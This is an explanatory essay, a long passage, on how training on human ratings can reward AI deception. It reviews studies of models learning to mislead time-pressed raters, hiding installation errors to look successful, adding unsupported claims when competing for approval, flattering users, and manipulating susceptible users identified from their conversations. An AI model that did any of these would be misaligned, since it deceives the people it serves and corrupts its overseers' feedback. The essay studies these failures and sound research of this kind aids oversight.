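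An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. They also say that popular training software often shortens texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its methods as standard practice.

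The critique doesn't overturn the finding that people who had the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. But it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The rerun suggests that a model can raise its score by answering correctly if both it and the reward model have access to the facts.

The rerun covered only one of the three versions and involved no human raters. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat the training. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings. All the language models in both experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 or 2024, so neither result is strong evidence about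 the larger systems of 2026.

### When raters see only part of the work

Raters may also lack information because a system does much of its work out of sight. A user who presses the thumbs-up button usually hasn't seen the web pages that the chatbot read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF therefore learns how good the system's actions look to her, which may differ from how good they are.

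One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 4 to the user and failure is worth −5, so an attempt is worth −0.5 on average and the assistant should not try. When the user sees no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has hidden a failure, so she values seeing no message at −0.5 on average.

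| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries to install and shows any error | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tries to install and hides any error | −0.5 | 1.75 |

Training on the rater's choices favours the third option. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the rater overestimates the system's results more than she would if it acted optimally. The definition concerns only her errors and does not require the system to intend to deceive.

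The opposite problem is called *overjustification*. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 4 to the user, but she suspects that silence means failure half the time, so she estimates its value at −0.5. If the system adds a long report proving that the installation worked, the time she spends reading it lowers the true value to 3, but she now estimates the value correctly. Training will favour the report, although she would have been better off without it.

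Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, any behaviour that looks best to her but isn't must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that she has clear values and chooses fairly consistently by them, so the problem does not depend on raters being careless or confused.

More suspicion would not solve the problem either. If the user in the first example took silence as proof of failure, she would judge leaving the computer alone to be worth −5, and training would favour an unwise attempt. She would rate correctly if she knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues regard that as unrealistic.

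A developer who knew what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the raters' true values. In other cases, different sets of values would lead to the same choices, so the developer could not tell them apart even with unlimited comparisons.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models become less truthful when they compete for approval. Two open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stick to the facts. A simulated audience of 20 people chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in one method, also on the audience's comments. Another AI model checked the trained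 models' sales pitches for misleading claims, and their campaign statements and posts for figures that weren't in the source.

Training on both the winning messages and the comments gave these results:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model, above 50% (percentage points) | Messages with such claims or figures, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9%, 1.3% |
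| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Untruthful messages became more common in five of the six cases. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make some of the changes look larger than they are. The 14% rise they report in deceptive marketing, for example, amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest increase, in Qwen's social media posts, is more serious, with about 31 more posts per thousand containing unsupported figures. But Llama's posts improved in the same task, so competition did not always make the models less truthful.

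The main limitation is that a single model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20 characters in the audience, so they probably shared many of its errors. When El and Zou described the characters by age, education and income instead of by short biographies, misleading sales claims still increased, but the average change in unsupported election figures was zero. Real buyers may also know enough about a product to reject a false claim.

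El and Zou also tested one of the sales models on people. In 925 choices between pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to its success rate with the simulated buyers. This is good evidence that the trained pitches appeal to people too. El and Zou did not measure whether the false claims contributed to that appeal or whether anyone believed them.

### Helping raters check answers

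Training on better judgments should produce a model that misleads people less, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. Under the earlier formula, if interest and shared error start with equal variances, help that halves the standard deviation of raters' shared error would raise the real part of the gain from 50% to 80%.

More time would probably help raters. In the reading task, the correct answers came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit, so readers can evidently find them given enough time. But the panels did not have to resist a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, and Wen and colleagues did not test raters with more than three minutes or compare raters of different skill. The programming raters all had experience with Python and still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, so some expertise is not enough to prevent such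 mistakes when time is short.

AI systems can also help raters by criticising an answer, breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program, or debating each other in front of a human judge. The results for debate are mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. In the 2024 study, a tool showed the judges whether quotations from the story were genuine, so they did not have to rely on how convincing an argument sounded.

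Wen and colleagues point out that few researchers have tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. The aids may work less well on these errors, because training favours the ones that raters overlook. An AI critic trained on the same raters' approval might miss them too.

Researchers can also look for signs of falsehood inside the model instead of in its answers. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that was almost perfect at identifying bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own model's wrong programs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats such a failure as evidence that the detector doesn't transfer between tasks, not that the model contains no sign of the falsehood.

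Raters may not need to check every answer. Suppose the reply with the invented study beats an honest reply 65% of the time when nobody checks, and always loses when somebody does. If raters check a randomly chosen share c of comparisons, the invented-study reply wins 0.65 × (1 − c) of them. This falls below half once they check more than about 23%, and training then favours the honest reply. The calculation assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is reasonable when checking whether a study exists, but much less so when checking whether its conclusions apply to this woman's mole.

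## Whether raters approve of answers that harm them

Checking can expose an invented study, but it can't help a rater who understands both answers and prefers the one that is worse for her. Suppose a woman left a close friend's wedding early without saying goodbye, and the friend has stopped returning her calls. She asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. One answer is that she did what was right for her and owes nobody an explanation. The other is that her friend was probably hurt and that she should apologise. Neither answer contains a factual error, but she prefers the first and may lose the friend by following it.

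The first answer may be an example of *sycophancy*, a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its user more than is warranted. But if she had good reason to leave, the answer is simply correct. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires deciding how much agreement is warranted.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared people with 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open ones. They measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took an explicit position.

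| Messages | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | 39% | 48% higher |
| 2,000 forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No figure | 47% |

The paper's main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If that is a relative increase, the models endorsed about 58% of the actions in the first row. But Cheng and colleagues label each model in their chart with its difference from the human rate, which suggests that the 49% is in percentage points and that the models endorsed about 87% on average.

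The forum posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers selected posts where readers had voted that the poster was at fault, so the human rate is 0% by design. A different group of readers would have sided with some of those posters. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead.

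The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit position. The typical model took a position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a 47% endorsement rate means it openly endorsed about one harmful act in ten. However, the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

### Three experiments on affirmation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how affirmation affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read either an affirming or a critical reply, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real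 conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either affirming or critical.

The table gives the difference between participants who got affirming replies and those who got critical ones, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
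| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

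Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label weakened the effect on people's judgment, although participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them. Those who saw the source as objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair". The effects also held across age groups, personalities and attitudes to AI.

### Whether affirmed participants were worse off

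These experiments show that people can prefer replies that make them more confident and less apologetic, but concluding that they prefer replies that harm them requires further steps.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they compared affirmed participants with people who had just been criticized. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than affirmation raising it. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants who felt more in the right may therefore well have been right.

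Repairing a conflict may also benefit the other person more than the rater. If the woman apologises for leaving the wedding, her friend will probably feel better. The woman gains too if the friendship is good for her, but if the friend has bullied her for years, she may be better off without it. Cheng and colleagues call apologising and making amends *prosocial*, meaning that they benefit others. They measured intentions within minutes of a single exchange and did not check later whether anyone had apologised or any relationship had recovered.

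In July 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng accepts that affirming replies made people less willing to make amends, but questions the comparison with human behaviour. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng doubts that highly rated online comments reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that less sycophantic systems might seem less caring and be harder to use.

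Cheng and colleagues agree in their published response that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers' judgments because users often expect an outside opinion. They leave open whether a comparison with friends would make the models look more or less sycophantic. But even if friends flatter just as much, a flattering answer could still be bad for the user.

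Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including two researchers from the *Science* study, followed people over a longer period in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics chosen because uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

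Participants who used the affirming chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than participants who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social interactions in real life, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers' analysis suggests that other people seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made participants feel almost as well understood as other people did.

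This is better evidence of harm to raters than a reduced willingness to apologise, because it concerns the participants' own lives and the comparison is with a neutral chatbot. But the difference is only 0.19 points, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They found no difference between the chatbots' effects on general emotional wellbeing. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with an affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. The measures differ from those in the *Science* study, so the results don't contradict each other, but this experiment adds to the suspicion that criticism produced part of the earlier effect.

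Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The affirming chatbot was the first choice of 54.6%, so a majority preferred it to each alternative, making it the Condorcet winner. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. In a separate study, people had said they valued emotional support much more from those close to them than from AI.

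### Whether preference data reward agreement

A liking for affirmation affects training only if it appears in the comparisons developers collect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that it does. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views, and then fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from these features.

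The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same.

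Sharma and colleagues also selected answers using the reward model used to train Claude 2. As they selected more strictly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's prompt, it selected more truthful answers. People tended to prefer a correction of a user's mistake to a well-written answer that confirmed the mistake, but not reliably.

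However, an answer that matches the user's views may simply be correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three public datasets. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model's judgments matched people's on about 92% of test items.

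| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. The datasets differed widely on unwarranted agreement. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena raters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points for Anthropic's raters, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally prefer agreement and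 so teach models to flatter. They suggest that the instructions may matter, because Chatbot Arena visitors may pick what they personally like while Community Alignment's raters may think more about values.

But training can magnify a small lead, as it can with the votes of strained raters. At the same penalty setting of 0.2, an affirming answer that wins 59% of comparisons would rise from half of the model's replies to about 86%. Answers in real datasets differ in many other ways, so this calculation doesn't predict how much sycophancy the datasets would cause. The large margin in Chatbot Arena is another reason for caution because it concerns the kind of question the wedding guest asked.

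Sycophancy can also come from AI judges, so a sycophantic model is not proof that its raters wanted flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose grading instructions emphasised qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that gave those qualities less weight. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result does not show that AI judges usually cause sycophancy.

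### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how approval can mislead a developer during testing as well as training. The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

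According to OpenAI's second account, the automated evaluations looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

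The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on users' immediate approval. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts the same kind of rating.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Users' reactions therefore helped expose the problem as well as cause it. OpenAI published no figures on how many users liked the update and did not measure whether it harmed them, so the episode is stronger evidence that approval is a weak test than that the update harmed users.

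### Harm to a few susceptible users

Average approval can also conceal harm to a small group. Suppose 2 users in 100 are trying to stop drinking but would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them to drink, while the other 98 would object. A model that encouraged everyone to drink would get very low ratings, but one that could recognise the two from their conversations would get the best ratings by encouraging only them.

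*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate susceptible users while treating others appropriately. Simulated users may be easier to identify or please than real ones. But if models did target real users this way, ordinary tests could easily miss it. When 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 testers has a 36% chance of including none.

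### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Models released before 2024 were often crudely sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that when a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recently studied what triggers subtler forms of sycophancy by testing 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to a different person, whereas a long impersonal text slightly reduced it. These findings matter because chatbots increasingly remember their users. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases,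 but had no evidence of a general effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 analysis of real conversations with Claude, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. Sycophancy has therefore persisted into 2026, but these studies used different models, questions and definitions, so they cannot show whether the newest systems flatter more or less than GPT-4o did.

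### When a system changes what people want

A chatbot that a rater uses every day may change her preferences, which have been assumed to be fixed so far. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using systems that seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and talking about themselves. This behavior is different from sycophancy, but it also raises the question of whether people approve of answers that harm them.

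Researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4 points, and people never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful overall.

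Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A comparison group who had only one conversation showed no such increase in demand a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues described a separation of "wanting" from "liking" and classed 23% of participants as wanting the system more while liking it less. Random variation in ratings would put some participants in that category anyway, so the difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. About one extra person fell into that category for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version.

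If a system changes people's preferences, developers need to decide which preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker so that a person's preferences can change over time and the system can influence them. Using θ_t for her preferences in week t, one way to judge a month is:

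total value = sum over weeks of (value of week t, judged by θ_t)

A system can raise this total by giving her what she wants, or by changing θ_t so that what it already does pleases her more.

Suppose the wedding guest starts talking to a chatbot every week for four weeks. At first she values a week of candid replies at 7 out of 10, a week of affirming replies at 4, and a week without a chatbot at 5. One week of affirming replies changes her tastes. She then values affirming replies at 9 and candid ones at 2, and still values no chatbot at 5. Candid replies leave her tastes as they were, and so does having no chatbot. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, which give these results:

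| Which preferences count | Candid and affirming replies compared | What the standard selects |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 7 against 4 | Candid |
| Those she has at the end | 7 against 9 | Affirming |
| Those she has each week | 7 against an average of 7.75 | Affirming |
| Her current ones, looking only at the next week | 7 against 4 | Candid |
| Those she would have had without the chatbot | 7 against 4 | Candid |
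| Those she has each week, but the chatbot may not alter how they develop | Affirming replies ruled out | Candid |
| Those that the designer considers authoritative | Depends on the designer | Either |
| All those she might come to have, each of which must favour the system over no chatbot | Each kind of reply fails by one set | No chatbot |

Judging the chatbot by the user's final preferences, or by those she holds each week, rewards it for making her easier to please. Judging it by her initial preferences avoids this but can also block improvement. If she initially wanted flattery, and candid replies would have taught her to value honesty, her initial preferences would still have favored flattery. A ban on altering how her preferences develop would also prevent the chatbot from teaching her to value honesty, and to apply it the developer would need to know how her preferences would have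 changed without the chatbot.

Looking only at the next week removes the reward for changing her tastes later, but her tastes may still change as a side effect. The relationship-seeking models in Kirk and colleagues' trial were more engaging in the first session, so a developer who looked only at immediate engagement ratings would still have chosen them.

Requiring approval from every set of preferences is safe but can rule out almost anything useful. In the example, it rejects the candid chatbot because of tastes she would acquire only by using the affirming one. Treating one set as authoritative avoids this problem, but the designer needs grounds for choosing that set, and those depend on the disputed question of what an interest is. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

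A developer who never considers the question still ends up using one of these standards. Thumbs-up ratings collected throughout the month record what the woman wants each week, so the affirming chatbot would score higher, even though she would have rejected it at the start.

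## Whose interests the raters speak for

A paid rater who compares the two replies to the wedding guest has no friendship at stake. She may be applying the company's rulebook, guessing what the guest needs, or voting for what she thinks a chatbot ought to do. She isn't reporting which reply would be better for her in any of these cases. *Voting and Democracy* (1995) distinguishes what people aim at when they vote from what they ought to aim at, and the same distinction applies to raters.

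### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A designer who disagrees with a rater then has no reason to defer to her. In *evidence*, raters supply information the designers lack, either about a fact (such as whether a dose of medicine is safe) or about public opinion (such as whether people find a word offensive). In *authority*, raters settle a question as representatives of the public, much like a small legislature. The designers then have a reason to follow the decision even if they think it is wrong.

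Each role calls for a different way of collecting and combining ratings:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own answers, or among raters | Majority's pick |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Majority's pick |
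| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | Percentages on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Suppose 73 of 100 raters call a joke harmless and 27 call it offensive. If the raters are judging on the designers' behalf, the 27 have probably misapplied the designers' policy. But if the developer wants to know how the public feels about the joke, the developer needs the 73–27 split, which is lost if only the majority's choice is kept.

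The roles also differ in whether the verdict should reflect the raters' own interests. When raters act as an extension of the designers, their verdict should match the designers' preferences, so it can be correct even if it is bad for every rater. When raters provide evidence about facts, their verdict should match the truth. A representative sample of people reporting their own preferences comes closest to a vote on the raters' interests, because it indicates what people like them want. Raters with the authority to decide may vote on their interests or on principle, and their decision counts either way.

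Coyne finds all of these roles in published work. InstructGPT is an example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the model was aligned to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff for applicants and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. A 2022 Anthropic project is closer to evidence. Its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Jury learning, another 2022 method, models each rater separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. Coyne classes it as authority because its designers accepted that no system could please everyone and that somebody had to choose.

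Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants favour blunt replies and 40 favour gentle ones, and the designers also favour gentle ones. If screening admits 30% of the first group and 90% of the second, the pool will have 18 raters from the first group and 36 from the second. This screening works if the raters' role is extension, but a developer who presented the two-to-one vote as public opinion would be reporting its own preference. Coyne warns that companies can use such claims to shift responsibility for a system's behaviour onto raters who had little real say.

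Coyne recommends collecting separate training data for each quality. Raters with relevant knowledge would judge facts, a sample of the public would indicate what people find offensive, and representatives would decide how a chatbot should handle political controversies. Designers could mostly choose the tone themselves, because they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the experiments on affirmation, in which a reply's attitude to the user changed how willing people were to apologise. Coyne also acknowledges that his proposal doesn't specify who decides when qualities conflict.

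### Votes that bind even when they miss people's interests

People often accept election results that they think are bad for them. On the *procedural view*, a fair vote gives them a reason to accept the result because of how the group decided, whatever the effects. Coyne notes that many philosophers see majority rule this way, particularly when the losers on one issue can win on another.

The procedural view can explain why excluding people from a vote would be wrong even if it improved the result. In an article on Mill, Turner points out that defenders of democracy who appeal only to good government lack a robust reason not to take the vote away from people whose votes make government worse. Similarly, a developer who valued raters only for their accuracy could drop any group that lowered it. On the procedural view, that group may have a claim to be heard regardless of its accuracy.

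Mill thought that everyone should have a voice in matters that directly concern them. By that standard, a chatbot's users have the strongest claim to a vote on its advice, perhaps along with others whom the advice affects, such as the wedding guest's friend. Being hired by a company to rate the advice does not by itself give a rater such a claim.

Coyne agrees that a lone rater has no authority over anyone. A group might gain authority if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. InstructGPT's contractors met neither condition. A variant of constitutional AI comes closer to meeting them, because a representative outside body writes the principles that the AI judge applies.

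Equal treatment can't fully justify voting, since a coin toss also treats both sides equally. Defenders of voting can reply that a coin toss ignores what people think. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts are binding partly because of how we select jurors and partly because juries tend to find the truth. That defence also depends partly on good judgment. If a vote binds people only because it was fair, its result isn't evidence that they will be better off.

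### Who the raters are

Both representation and public opinion depend on who is in the pool of raters. According to Coyne, few datasets are properly representative or diverse, because ratings are expensive and developers rely heavily on online workers.

A *representative* pool matches the make-up of the population, while a *diverse* one includes a wide range of people, whatever their numbers. Representation matters more for measuring public opinion, but diversity matters more for finding harms, because people may not foresee how an answer could hurt someone in a different position. If a developer drew 40 raters at random, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none belonged to a group that makes up 1% of the public. A developer worried about harm to that group would have to recruit its members deliberately.

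An unbalanced pool can also reverse the result. Suppose users fall into two equal groups, and 70% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer gentle replies, which is 45% of all users. If 80% of raters come from the first group, gentle replies win with 60% of the vote. The developer can correct this by giving each rater from the second group four times as much weight. But in a pool of 40, only eight raters come from that group, and each would then control more than 6% of the total vote.

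How much people really differ is harder to establish. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimates the preferences of 2,387 people on 15 features of chatbot answers, using the Community Alignment dataset of over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people. These people often wanted opposite things, whereas in data on allocating kidneys and donated food, people mostly agreed on which features were good and differed in how much weight to give them. In a simulation of a chatbot trained on everyone's pooled choices, some people were worse off than if the chatbot had picked between answers at random.

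These results seem to conflict with the PRISM data, where personal information barely improved predictions, perhaps partly because each participant supplied so little data. But some of the disagreement in Community Alignment may be noise, because the researchers included people with as few as 20 comparisons, very few for estimating 15 separate tastes. Neither result measures how far people's interests differ, since two users may want different tones and still be equally badly served by a wrong diagnosis.

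### The mixed-motivation problem

Even a perfectly representative group can reach a verdict that suits only a minority of its members if they are answering different questions. Imagine that 100 people vote on a policy that would benefit 40 and harm 60. The 40 vote for it because it benefits them. The 60 vote for whatever they think is best for everyone, and 20 of them wrongly think the policy is best. The policy passes 60 to 40.

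The policy would have failed if everyone had voted in the same spirit. Assume that a third of all voters, spread evenly across both groups, make the mistake about the common good:

| How people vote | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on their own interests | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone votes on the common good | About 33 | About 67 |
| The 40 vote on their interests, the 60 on the common good | 60 | 40 |

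The 40 raters who judge their own interests are all correct, and so are two thirds of the others, who judge the common good. Both groups do better than chance, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. But the theorem also requires all jurors to answer the same question, and these two groups are answering different ones.

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this problem in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). In his own example, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises, only 20% of voters think the policy serves the common good. It still wins with 52%, made up of the 40% whom it suits and a fifth of the remaining 60%. In general, if a policy suits a share m of voters, and a share q of the rest wrongly believe it is good for all, its support is:

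m + (1 − m) × q

When m is 40%, the policy passes once q exceeds one sixth. But the example works only if the people who gain vote selfishly and the people who lose do not. If half of each group in the first example voted on their interests and half on the common good, the policy would get only about 37 votes.

Raters can have mixed motives even if none of them is selfish. Coyne notes that OpenAI told its contractors to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves open whether they should use the company's standards, the public's or their own. He thinks this kind of vagueness may help explain why raters so often disagree.

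Suppose that blunt replies are better for 60% of anxious speakers, and that 100 raters resemble those speakers and know what suits them. Thirty raters follow guidelines that favour warmth, so they all pick the warm reply. Another 40 choose the reply that suits them, which is the warm one for 16 of them. The other 30 guess what users want, and 12 of them wrongly guess that users want warmth. The warm reply wins 58 to 42, but it would have lost 60 to 40 if all the raters had chosen what suits them or if all had guessed.

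The designers may be content with that if they wanted warmth. But the 58% measures neither what users want nor what the guidelines require. A developer could avoid the problem by asking raters one clear question, or could ask them which question they were answering and keep each group's answers separate. Motives may matter for other reasons too. Lovett, writing about American democracy, objects that political scientists judge voters' motives only by the policies they lead to and ignore how those motives affect democracy's intrinsic value.

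### Raters who misreport their preferences

A rater who cares about the outcome may also do better by lying. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking under any voting rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, as long as three or more options can win and no one person always gets her way. A rule under which nobody can gain by lying is called *strategyproof*.

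Raters can easily manipulate the Borda count. In the earlier example where the third answer is a refusal to help, the warm reply narrowly wins if every rater ranks the refusal last. But if just over 2% of raters, all of whom favour bluntness, pretend to prefer the refusal to the warm reply, the blunt reply wins.

Raters can also exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a method that estimates each rater's values separately and then picks the answer with the highest total value. Suppose Ann cares only about warmth and Ben only about detail. One answer has 0.5 of each quality, and the other has 0.75 warmth and no detail.

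| | Balanced answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ann if she pretends to dislike detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ann pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Pretending raises Ann's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a worse case, in which one rater pretends to strongly like a feature that nobody cares about and the average value falls almost to zero.

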